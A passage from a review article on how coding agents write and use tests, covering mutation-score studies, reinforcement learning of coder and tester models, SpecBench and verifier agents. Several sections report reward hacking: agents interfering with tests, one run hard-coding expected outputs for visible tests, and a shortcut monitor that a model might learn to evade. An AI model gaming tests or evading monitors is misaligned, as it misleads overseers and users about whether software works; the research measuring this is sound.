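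To test whether not knowing the expected results was holding the agents back, Egashira and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the real program while it wrote tests. This gave it a nearly perfect oracle, because it could look up the correct output for any input. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. So on this benchmark, the agents' main weakness is failing to think of the right inputs. More reasoning helped somewhat, raising Sol's score from 31.3% at the lowest setting to 46.5% at the highest. Combining the test suites of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash helped less. Together they killed 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus alone, so the three models tended to overlook the same requirements.

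The oracle problem is smaller here than in ordinary work because the researchers repeatedly rewrote each specification to remove gaps and contradictions. When they replaced the specifications for 30 of the programs with the developers' own documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%, and the share of valid tests fell from 86.7% to 75.4%.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. Part of this is well supported, since even with an unusually clear specification, the best agent left nearly half of the sampled requirements without a test that would catch a violation. But the contrast between 55.5% of mutants killed and 91.8% of reference tests passed is misleading, because the two figures are on different scales. A mutant that fails one of the 679 reference tests passes 99.9% of them, so it would score higher than every agent's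 program in the table. A program that passes 91.8% fails about 56 tests, which gives a suite many more chances to detect a fault and also means that the agents had not fully built the software.

The mutants are also unusually hard to catch because the researchers deliberately kept faults that few reference tests detect. They acknowledge that real faults may be distributed differently. The reference suites score 100% because of how the researchers built the mutants, and the study includes no comparison with people who write tests from the same specifications. A coding agent wrote most of the reference tests, starting from each project's existing tests and the behaviour of the real program, so agents can evidently produce a demanding suite when they have more to work from.

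A suite that kills half of the mutants would almost certainly reject a program with dozens of faults, unless the agent overlooked the same requirements when writing both. Egashira and colleagues did not run the agents' suites on the agents' own programs, so for now the better evidence comes from FEATUREARC, where agents ended on a passing test in about 70% of the stages they got wrong.

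## Optimising code to pass tests in training and long search

Developers use test results to check programs and guide repairs, but also as a target for optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a computer scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In a long search, an agent writes many versions of a program and builds on those that score best. When the score is the number of tests passed, both processes favour correct programs, but also incorrect ones whose faults the tests miss.

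### How selection weakens a test suite

Suppose that of every 100 programs a model writes, 10 are right, 89 are wrong and fail the tests, and one is wrong but passes. The false pass rate is one in 90, which is very good. But if training or search keeps only the programs that pass, one in 11 of those is wrong. Every remaining wrong program passes, so the false pass rate is now 100%, and the same tests can no longer separate right programs from wrong ones. If wrong programs that pass are easier to write than right ones, further optimisation may increase their share.

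In the shop example, tests at 60 and 10 give the programs with `>` and `>=` the same reward. A misguided test at 50 is worse because it gives the faulty program the higher reward, which teaches the model to make the mistake. Agents also sometimes interfere with the tests.

### Training one model to write both programs and tests

One response is to train the test writer as well, so that the tests improve along with the programs. (AdverTest also sets a test writer against an opponent, but it doesn't train either model.) Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, train a single model in both roles. Their method, CURE, does the following for each problem:

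```
have the model write 16 programs and 16 tests
run every program on the generated tests and the reference tests
count a program as right if it passes all the reference tests
reward each program for the number of reference tests it passes
reward each generated test for separating right from wrong programs
train the model on both sets of rewards
```

The test results form a table with one row per program and one column per test. The entry B<sub>l,k</sub> is 1 if program l passes test k and 0 if it fails.

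To decide what makes a good test, Wang and colleagues ask when one can pick the right program by counting passes. They assume that a right program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. On average, each generated test then puts a right program ahead of a wrong one by

μ = p<sub>u</sub>(1 − p<sub>01</sub>) − (1 − p<sub>u</sub>)p<sub>00</sub>.

Here p<sub>u</sub> is the chance that a generated test is correct, p<sub>01</sub> is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p<sub>00</sub> is the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. The first term covers correct tests that the wrong program fails, and the second covers incorrect tests that it passes.

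With p<sub>u</sub> = 0.6, p<sub>01</sub> = 0.4 and p<sub>00</sub> = 0.1, μ is 0.32. When μ is positive, the right program wins with probability at least 1 − e<sup>−μ²m/8</sup> for m tests, which approaches 1 as m grows. But if the programs and tests share a misreading of the task, the three values might be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Then μ is −0.16, and adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to win. The result also assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when one model writes them all for the same task.

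CURE estimates μ for each test from the table. Leaving out a constant factor, the reward for test k is

R<sub>k</sub> = −Σ<sub>l</sub> (1 − I<sub>l</sub>)B<sub>l,k</sub> + V<sub>k</sub> × Σ<sub>l</sub> (1 − I<sub>l</sub>).

I<sub>l</sub> is 1 if program l is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the first sum counts the wrong programs that pass the test and the second counts all the wrong programs. V<sub>k</sub> is 1 if every right program passes the test and 0 otherwise. (The paper writes V<sub>k</sub> as a product over all the programs, which would be 0 whenever any of them is wrong, but its explanation makes clear that only the right programs count.)

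A test that every right program passes therefore earns a point for each wrong program it catches. A test that fails a right program loses a point for each wrong program that passes it. Here are the rewards for four tests of three shipping programs:

| Test | `>=` (right) | `>` (wrong) | Always charges 5 (wrong) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 10, expects 5 | passes | passes | passes | 0 |
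| Order of 60, expects 0 | passes | passes | fails | 1 |
| Order of 50, expects 0 | passes | fails | fails | 2 |
| Order of 50, expects 5 | fails | passes | passes | −2 |

A simpler reward would give a test one point whenever all the right programs pass it. The first three tests would then get the same reward, so training would not push the model to try an order of 50, where it might get the expected result wrong. It would learn to write safe, trivial tests like the first one. When Wang and colleagues tried this simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of incorrect ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's reward.

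CURE improved the tests far more than the programs. On problems from the contest site CodeForces, the share of a 14-billion-parameter model's tests that were correct rose from 20.7% to 82.3%. The share of problems it solved rose from 7.3% to 12.1% with one attempt, and from 12.5% to 25.9% when it wrote 16 programs and chose the one that passed the most of its own tests.

CURE needs reference tests but not reference solutions. These tests determine which programs count as correct, and they alone determine the programs' rewards. In the main experiment, the model was therefore never rewarded for writing programs that passed its own tests.

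### Setting a coder against a tester

Two other methods train separate models with opposing goals. *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) presents UTRL, which alternates between training a tester model to catch a coder model's mistakes and training the coder to pass the tester's tests. Each task comes with a reference solution, and UTRL ignores any test that this solution fails. The tester's main reward is the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one of the remaining tests. For example, if the reference solution passes three of the tester's five tests, and four of the coder's six programs fail at least one of those three, this reward is 4/6.

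The tester gets a second reward for validity,

valid tests / max(number of tests, 12).

Without the second reward, more than half of the tester's tests were invalid, according to Lee and colleagues' 2026 project page. Without the minimum of 12 in the denominator, the tester learned to write only two or three trivial tests, because a suite of two valid tests would score 100% instead of 2/12.

The UTRL coder solved 15.3% of a set of contest problems, compared with 15.9% for a coder trained on human-written tests. A coder trained on a fixed set of tests written by GPT-4o stayed below 12%. Lee and colleagues attribute UTRL's lead over this third coder to its adaptive tests, but the two coders' tests also came from different sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation.

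In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also let the tester read the program it is trying to break. They argue that this would be risky if one model wrote both the programs and the tests, because it could earn easy rewards for its programs by writing weak tests. With two models, the tester gains nothing when a program passes. It might still copy a fault from the code into a test, as models did in the experiments on tests written after seeing the code. Code-A1 therefore runs each test's input on a reference solution and corrects the expected result if it is wrong. It also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed, and runs new programs on those too.

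In one example, the coder's program had to find all distinct sets of three numbers with a given sum. It passed every human-written test, but returned the same set more than once when the input contained repeated numbers. The trained tester exposed the fault with a test that used the input −2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on three benchmarks. In self-play, one model writes both the programs and the tests, but doesn't see the programs when it writes the tests.

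| Size of model (parameters) | Before training | Trained on human-written tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| 3 billion | 60.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| 7 billion | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

Code-A1's advantage over human-written tests is about a point or less, but even matching them is useful because good tests take a lot of work to write. Its tester is not yet reliable enough to use on its own. On a benchmark of real functions, only 37% of the largest tester's tests were correct.

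### Training without an outside signal

All three methods start with a way to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. CURE uses reference tests, while UTRL and Code-A1 use reference solutions. *ATGen* (2025), a related method, also uses a reference test suite, to find faulty programs that its current tests accept. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), another related method, kept only 6,318 of its initial 25,433 problems because each needed at least 50 tests and a submitted solution that passed them all.

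Wang, Yang and colleagues came closest to removing the outside signal. They trained a larger model using only tests written by a small, CURE-trained model as the reward. The larger model improved about as much as it did with reference tests. But the small model had learned to write tests with the help of reference tests, so the reward still depended on them indirectly. The result is encouraging for tasks that resemble the training problems, but less informative about others.

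The Code-A1 paper suggests that agreement among several programs might one day replace the reference solution. Some filters for generated tests already rely on agreement, but Liang and colleagues warn that this can preserve a shared misunderstanding. Using agreement as a training reward could also strengthen the misunderstanding, because a model that usually reads "50 or more" as "more than 50" would be rewarded for writing `>` in its code and expecting 5 in its tests.

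### Long searches against supplied tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied long searches on 30 large programming tasks, whose reference programs ranged from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. For each task, the agents received a specification and a suite of visible tests, and revised their programs over many steps to pass the tests. The researchers supplied the tests and checked that a reference program passed them all, so wrong expected results were not the problem.

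Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests mostly combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query and then filters the groups. The main measure is the gap

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of the model or search method, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a gap of 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores with each of three search methods. Weaker models tended to have larger gaps. The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Program size explains only about a fifth of the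 variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to any single task.

In one run, the agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that stored the expected outputs for the visible tests. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the compiler because of its higher visible score.

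Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. This label seems too broad, because unfinished or mistaken work also produces a gap. The researchers' own inspection found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join. An honest programmer who hadn't yet connected the two features would get the same result.

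Their other experiments also suggest that some of the gap comes from the difficulty of the tasks. When they added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap barely changed on several tasks, and for the C compiler it grew by 25 points. For an SQL database, however, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to do that work but had lacked tests that required it.

SpecBench also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without access to SpecBench's tests. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. Its developers had relied on a test suite of valid programs, which could not reveal this fault.

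Researchers could separate the effect of optimisation from ordinary difficulty by having agents build the same programs without access to the visible tests and measuring the gap again. Until someone does that, the gap is good evidence that passing the visible tests overstates how well a program works, but weaker evidence of what causes this.

More searching did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings widened it. An earlier study by the same group, included in the SpecBench paper, found a stronger effect when agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The agents saw only how fast each piece of code ran in isolation, while the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole model with it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement was 26 percentage points higher than the share with a real one after 10 steps, and 58 points higher after 100.

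The same study had agents periodically review their own search history for signs that they were exploiting the score, but this was not a dependable substitute for a better measure. On the graphics tasks, the share of runs with a visible improvement but no real one fell from 78.5% to about 60% in the two best settings, but did not fall in two others. On a second set of tasks, one of the two best settings raised the share from 44% to 65%.

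### Updating the checks as the model improves

Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed check can keep guiding a model as it improves. Tests capture only part of what a user wants, and a model in training learns to exploit what they miss as well as to do the task. The team concludes that the checks must develop along with the model.

The Qwen Team's claim is about a single model that trains against the same check for a long time. SpecBench found smaller gaps in stronger models, but it compared different models that had not trained on its tests, so its result doesn't contradict the claim. A model can be better at building software in general and still learn to exploit a particular reward.

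The team's evidence includes two changes to training on real software issues. The first was a quality filter, in which an agent reads each task and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the task, and others required the output to contain a typo. Measured against human labels, the best version of the filter identified tasks whose tests matched the instructions with 76% precision and 87% recall. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks, while results on a third benchmark stayed about the same.

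The second change was a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and lowers the reward if the agent appears to have used a shortcut instead of solving the task. During training, another agent looks for new kinds of shortcut and adds them to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three benchmarks:

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
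| Passed the tests using a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The paper's introduction credits the filter and the monitor together, but the detailed results compare training with and without the monitor. With the monitor, the total pass rate (bottom row, the sum of the other two rows) fell by almost 8 points, even though legitimate solutions became much more common. Choosing by test results alone would therefore have favoured the model trained without the monitor, which was worse.

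These figures may overstate how well the monitor works, since it helped train the model and also decided which solutions counted as legitimate. The model may have learned partly to avoid shortcuts and partly to avoid detection. An independent review of the solutions would help distinguish the two. The experiment compares a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, so it supports monitoring more directly than the claim that a fixed monitor would fail.

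UTRL provides more direct evidence for that claim. By the end of the first round, the tester had stopped improving and found faults in 62.6% of the coder's programs. After the coder had trained against those tests, the tester found faults in only 37.5%, probably in part because more of the programs were correct. But further training of the tester raised the figure to 44.7%. UTRL counts only tests that the reference solution passes, so the old tester had been missing real faults in the improved coder's programs. The retrained tester could find some of them because the reference solution still showed which tests were valid.

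## Experiments with checks from outside the agent's own code

A coding agent doesn't have to work out the expected result of each test itself. It can check its program against a general rule, a second run, another program, another agent's reading of the specification, or a specification in formal notation. UTRL and Code-A1 relied on an outside source of this kind, a reference solution, but an agent at work seldom has one. Here is how each check would treat the shipping program with `>`:

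| Check | Source of the verdict | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based test | A rule for all valid inputs | The fee is always 0 or 5 | Passes |
| Metamorphic test | A known relation between two runs | Listing the same goods in another order leaves the fee unchanged | Passes |
| Differential test | Another program | The fee matches the one from the shop's old program | Fails at 50 if the old program is right there |
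| Separate agent | A second reading of the specification | An order of 50 ships free | Fails if the agent reads "50 or more" correctly |
| Formal proof | A specification in formal notation | The fee is 0 whenever the total is at least 50 | No proof exists |

A property-based test has a generator that draws valid inputs and an oracle that checks a rule on each one. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim under test as

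for every x in X, pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)),

where f is the program, pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and P is the rule. The test tries a sample of inputs because there are usually too many to try them all. The agent no longer has to calculate a separate output for each input, which removes many slips. But a rule can require too little. In the paper's example, a test that a sorting function's output is in order still passes if the function drops elements. A rule can also contain the original misreading. "Every order up to 50 costs 5 to ship" would enforce the shop's fault.

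A metamorphic test compares two runs whose inputs differ in a known way, so nobody has to know the right output for either. This avoids wrong expected values, but the test misses any mistake that affects both runs equally. For example, the program with `>` charges 5 for a basket worth 50 whatever the order of the goods, so a test that only reorders the goods doesn't catch the mistake.

A differential test can expose a misreading if the other program doesn't share it. The shop's old program, if somebody else wrote it, is a better comparison than a second program by the same agent, which is more likely to repeat the misreading. Shared mistakes also make voting among several versions less helpful than one would hope.

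An agent that writes tests from the specification alone can't copy a fault from the code, and it may think of inputs that the code's author overlooked, but it can still misread the specification in the same place the author did.

A formal proof covers every input, including those that tests miss, but it still depends on the formal specification. An agent that translates "50 or more" as `total > 50` can prove the faulty program correct. If its specification leaves out the fee for a total of exactly 50, it can prove both programs correct.

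### Property-based tests written by models

In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) compared property-based tests, which check a rule on random inputs, with ordinary tests, which check specific examples. They took 16 of HumanEval's standard solutions that fail the larger HumanEval+ suite and had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, an ordinary test might check that the list 1, 2, 3 returns 3. The property-based test generates random lists and compares the result with the last element of the sorted list.

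Each kind of test detected 11 of the 16 faults (68.75%), and together they detected 13 (81.25%). The researchers first removed tests with wrong expected outputs or wrong rules, so the experiment compares the inputs the two methods cover. It doesn't show which method produces correct oracles more often.

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, used rules to repair programs that models had written. Their system works as follows:

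```
generator: write a program
repeat up to five times:
    tester: write five properties from the task description
    discard any property that the task's example tests contradict
    tester: write 64 inputs
    run the program on them with the property checks inserted
    if every check and example test passes, stop
    send back the shortest failing input and the broken property
    generator: revise the program
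```

In one example, a program that should split a number into its prime factors is given 4 and returns factors that multiply to 2. A tester can catch this fault without knowing the correct factors by checking whether the returned factors multiply to the original number.

The table shows the percentage of problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved. Self-Debug was the best, or tied for best, of the other repair methods in these four rows, and it had the same limit of five revisions.

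| Problems | First program | Self-Debug | PGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 97.2 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| MBPP | 93.5 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.1 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| CodeContests | 42.1 | 49.9 | 55.9 |

On SWE-bench, the same model fixed 70.2% of issues with PGS and 65.5% with an ordinary agent.

The wording of the feedback also mattered. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, models solved 28.1% at first, 32.0% after seeing a failed example with its expected output, and 36.2% after seeing the same failure described as a broken rule. Short counterexamples worked better than long ones.

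He et al. argue that properties protect against shared mistakes because checking an answer is easier than producing one. On 100 contest problems, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters wrote correct programs for 63% and verified correctly on 87%. On the hardest third, it wrote correct programs for 32% and verified correctly on 76%. Discarding properties that contradicted the example tests raised correct verification across all 100 problems from 87% to 93%.

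This supports the argument for tasks that are hard to program but easy to state. The argument is weaker for misreadings, because a mistaken rule can still fit the examples. If the shop's only examples were orders of 60 and 10, the filter would keep the mistaken rule that every order up to 50 costs 5. A correct rule can also be too weak to catch a fault. When the researchers inserted the checks into programs, the share that gave a silent wrong answer fell from 25.3% to 12.6%, so about half of the wrong answers broke no rule.

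The gains persisted when other models served as the tester. But on LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1 solved slightly more problems with itself as the tester (76.5%) than with Qwen3-30B (76.1%) or Qwen2.5 (74.9%). The results show that a smaller model can supply useful rules. They don't show that using a different model removed mistakes that DeepSeek-R1 makes as both coder and tester, although a weaker tester's own errors could have hidden such a benefit.

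Property-based tests look more impressive on established software. Naziri and colleagues had an agent write them for ten programs, including PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed after the models' training data ended. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, rejected three, and not yet replied to most of the others.

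For 78% of the tests, the project's documentation stated the property being tested, so the oracles came largely from people who knew what the software should do. About 41% of the oracles compared the output with that of another run or another implementation. An agent that has just written a new program has neither documentation for it nor an established implementation to compare it with. False alarms are common even with documentation. In an earlier run of this agent's method on Python packages, its developers reviewed 50 of the more highly ranked reports and judged 28 to be real bugs.

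### A verifier that starts from the specification

Hamdi and colleagues got their best results on engineering programs by having a second agent do the testing. Sion and April tested that idea in more detail on three small Python services, each with a specification of ten requirements. They wrote the service for documents and payments themselves, and had two outside models write the ones for room bookings and equipment loans. Each service had a correct reference program, a few visible tests, a larger hidden suite and 14 to 17 planted faults (46 in total). Every faulty version passed the visible tests and failed the hidden suite.

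The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to make all the tests pass. A verifier then started in a fresh session. In its first phase it saw the specification and the class name, but no code. In its second phase it also read the program and tried to kill up to six mutants that had survived its tests. When one of the verifier's tests failed, the builder learned the input, the observed behaviour and the relevant requirement, but didn't see the test. The builder could reject a complaint that contradicted the specification.

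The builder's final program passed every visible and hidden test in all 15 runs, five per service. The comparison therefore rests on the planted faults. The table shows the percentage that each set of tests detected:

| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1 | 84.7 | 93.3 | 85.1 |
| Claude verifier, specification only | 84.3 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
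| Claude verifier, specification and code | 91.4 | 96.5 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| Claude verifier, both phases | 92.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.5 verifier, both phases | 72.9 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 85.1 |

Sion and April registered in advance the hypothesis that the two-phase Claude verifier would detect more faults than the builder's tests. The verifier did better on 11 faults and worse on one, with 34 ties (p = 0.006). On the two services written by outside models, it did better on seven faults and worse on none, though all seven were in the booking service.

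The missed faults mostly involved interactions that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. For example, the payment service uses an idempotency key, a label that stops a repeated request from charging twice. The specification ties the key to the user, but one planted fault tied it to the login session. Another fault made the same change to the markers that divide long lists into pages. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the two-phase verifier's tests caught them 6 times out of a possible 10.

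The study's other registered hypothesis was that changing the verifier's provider would make a difference. GPT-5.5 did worse than Claude on 13 faults and better on none. Although the GPT-5.5 verifier ran in a fresh session and was a different model from the builder, it detected no more faults than the builder, so neither kind of separation guarantees better tests. The two-phase Claude verifier also used about 126,000 tokens per run beyond what the builder used. The experiment did not give the builder the same budget to extend its own tests, so some of the Claude verifier's advantage may come from the extra tokens.

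After the runs, the researchers found a defect in their setup. It called every test without arguments, so tests that needed arguments crashed on every program, including the correct one. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. When they rescored the same tests without the defect, the Claude verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on none.

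Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests had expected results that were actually wrong, but one wrong test can block a release. Even after the correction, the two-phase Claude verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. None of the programs got worse, because the builder rejected the bad complaints. In one run, it worked out that the verifier's tests had received no arguments. The models in the 2025 repair experiments often changed correct programs when they received bad complaints.

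The verifier that started from the specification also raised questions about it. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents service. In three of five runs with the specification alone, and in all five with both phases, Claude asked whether an empty idempotency key is valid. Neither the builder nor the verifier that had the code from the start ever asked.

The study found no case in which code and tests shared a misreading, but a shared misreading can only show up when the program is wrong, and this builder wrote no wrong programs. The result therefore doesn't contradict the shared errors that Hamdi and colleagues found or the misread specifications in *FEATUREARC*. For the same reason, the experiment can't estimate the false pass rate for the agent's own mistakes. It measures how well the tests would protect a correct program from later faults.

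A strong builder and precise specifications may explain the lack of errors. After a pilot, the researchers rewrote the documents specification to state four subtle interactions exactly, and the hidden tests avoided points the specification left open. Model strength is probably not the only reason, since the agents in *FEATUREARC* included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Those agents had to make large changes to existing projects, often on top of their own earlier mistakes, while the services here were small and new.

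### When the specification is incomplete

Software issue reports are rarely as precise as those specifications. In *REAgent*, Kuang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had an agent search the repository and write a fuller requirement before attempting a repair. One Django issue report did not give the encoding name for files ending in `.Z`. An ordinary agent assumed it was "Z" and wrote a wrong patch. REAgent's requirement included the correct type, `application/x-compress`, which led to a correct patch.

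REAgent then writes a patch and ten test scripts from the requirement. If the patch fails any script, another agent looks for conflicts, omissions and ambiguities in the requirement, and the system revises it and tries again. Kuang and colleagues checked the scripts against the benchmark's correct patches. A script counted as correct only if it reproduced the original bug, passed after the correct patch, and contained regression tests that passed throughout. The table shows the percentage of correct scripts:

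| Benchmark and model | Plain prompt | REAgent, one round | REAgent, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.0 | 26.2 | 46.0 |
| SWE-bench Lite, Qwen-Plus | 15.1 | 22.1 | 56.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.9 | 19.9 | 36.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen-Plus | 13.3 | 27.4 | 47.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.6 | 15.0 | 30.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Qwen-Plus | 10.4 | 23.9 | 44.0 |

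Better requirements led to better tests, but in five of the six settings most scripts were still incorrect after four rounds. Some of the incorrect scripts may be harmless, failing only to reproduce the bug. The scripts were still useful for comparing attempts. On 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek fixed 46 with REAgent, compared with 34 when a language model judged the requirement in place of running tests.

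The extra information can remove mistakes caused by a gap in the report if the repository contains the missing detail. But the patch and the tests both follow the same requirement, so an error in that requirement can appear in both.

### Running a test with and without the patch

When an agent repairs a bug, the original faulty code provides another outside check. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) call their method differential verification in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*. An agent writes a test that should reproduce the bug, and the system runs it with and without the patch. This compares two versions of one project, so the agent doesn't need a second program that does the same job.

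If the test fails without the patch and passes with it, the patch has changed the behaviour the test checks. The candidate scores 1.0, or 1.2 if the project's existing tests also pass and the new test runs the changed lines. Either score is enough to stop the search. If the test passes both times, it never exercised the bug, so the candidate scores zero and the system stops looking for repairs in that part of the code.

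With the model Qwen3-Coder-30B, this search fixed 264 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Eight ordinary attempts per issue fixed 234 and took about twice as many steps. In another comparison, the agent submitted a patch and then reviewed it up to three times, with instructions to assume the patch was wrong. This fixed 184 issues, compared with 189 for a single attempt without review, and most reviews changed no code.

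Mohsin and colleagues then removed one part of the search at a time:

| Version of the search | Issues fixed (of 500) | Share fixed | Steps per fixed issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 264 | 52.8% | 503 |
| No early stopping | 264 | 52.8% | 728 |
| No check of existing tests or changed lines | 261 | 52.2% | 511 |
| No ruling out of locations | 256 | 51.2% | 598 |
| Half as many combinations of location and approach | 246 | 49.2% | 452 |
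| No run without the patch | 237 | 47.4% | 665 |

Removing the run without the patch caused the largest loss, 27 issues, and erased nearly all of the advantage over eight ordinary attempts. Part of this loss is indirect, because the system needs that run to tell which locations to rule out. But removing only the step that rules out locations lost just 8 issues.

The method removes empty tests, such as one that checks an order of 60 when the complaint is about an order of 50. It doesn't remove a misreading shared by the patch and the test. If the agent wrongly decides that an order of 50 should cost 3 to ship, it can write a patch that charges 3 and a test that expects 3. The test fails without the patch and passes with it, so the wrong patch gets a high score. The method is also less useful for a new function, because almost any test will fail before the function exists.

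### Asking an agent to use a technique

In the studies above, researchers built the check into the system. A developer might instead tell an agent to use property-based testing or a theorem prover. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Dan Luu (2026) measured the effect of 26 such prompts on a single large task, implementing the Zstandard compression format in Rust. The task came from an earlier experiment, in which Luu gave agents the published standard and its corrections, but no internet access and none of the tests.

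The conditions included no extra instruction, the joke instruction "Make no mistakes", various kinds of testing, and several formal methods tools. Luu also tried four "skills", files of instructions that an agent can load. Luu ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of reasoning effort, 80 times per condition at each level. The main measure was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

Luu recorded six predictions beforehand. Luu predicted that test-driven development, which means writing tests before code, would underperform (55% confidence). Luu also expected that formal methods would not outperform (52%), that none of three ready-made testing skills would outperform (55% to 65%), and that the instruction "Make no mistakes" would not beat no instructions (95%). Luu counts all six as correct. "Make no mistakes" did score slightly higher than no instructions, but the agents behaved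 the same way and the gap looked like chance.

No condition stood out by much, and agents without extra instructions scored well above average. At the higher effort level, property-based testing and fuzzing did a little better on average than formal methods. The exact ranking means little, because with 80 runs a condition with a true success rate of 50% could easily score anywhere from 39% to 61%. Luu also tried 40 runs per condition on the email protocol IMAP, with similar results.

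The records of what agents did are more informative than the scores. Each row covers 160 runs:

| Instruction | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| QuickCheck (property-based tests) | Checked only one property in 63 runs |
| Metamorphic testing | Checked sensible relations, but not where mistakes were common |
| Differential testing | Made some comparison in 135 runs, but never wrote two full programs |
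| Fuzzing | Generated well-structured random inputs in 10 runs, and found real bugs in five of them |
| TLA+ (formal models) | Wrote a model in 159 runs, with no sign that one led to a change in the Rust code |
| Verus (proofs about Rust code) | Proved abstract facts, but nothing about the program itself |
| Kani (checks Rust code against stated properties) | Caught a non-trivial bug in one run |

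Differential testing might have caught some bugs, but agents tended to write the same calculation twice and make the same mistake both times. Some Verus proofs were empty because their conclusions only repeated their assumptions. Several agents used an automatic solver to prove facts about a calculation in the format, then wrote that calculation with the wrong operator, so even a valid proof did not show that the program worked.

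Naming a technique was not enough to get this model to use it much. Because the agents hardly used the techniques, these results don't show that the techniques are ineffective. Agents seemed somewhat better with proptest, a property-based testing library that sometimes helped by reducing a failure to a simpler input.

Test-driven development did poorly in Luu's experiment, which complicates the case for writing tests before code based on Konstantinou and colleagues' results. Their experiment held the programs fixed, whereas Luu's agents had to write the program as well as the tests. When told to use test-driven development, the agents wrote twice as many tests as usual, but the tests often avoided the hard cases. For a feature that splits data into four streams, many tests used four identical streams, so they couldn't detect whether the program had mixed them up. One commenter suggested that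 people who write tests first know less about which parts will be difficult.

A short skill that Luu wrote in about two minutes, and had expected to do badly, scored highest. Agents using it were supposed to list likely mistakes and alternative readings before writing any code, then find an input on which those readings give different results. In the shop example, that input would be an order of exactly 50. Agents were also supposed to work out risky results again in a fresh session, but they almost never did. In one run, the agent correctly identified bit order as a risk and derived the answer separately. It then tested the code with a sequence that reads the same in both directions, so the test passed even though the program had the bits backwards.

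## Reports from companies that use these loops

The experiments described so far scored tests against known answers, such as planted faults, hidden tests or a correct program. A company that runs a test generator on its own code has no such answers, because nobody knows in advance which changes are faulty. It can instead count how many of the generated tests its engineers accept and how many reported failures turn out to be real faults. Most of the published figures come from Meta.

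### Adding coverage at Meta

*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, which extends human-written test classes (files that group the tests for one component). A language model writes extra tests, and TestGen-LLM keeps only those that build, pass five times out of five, and run at least one line that no existing test runs.

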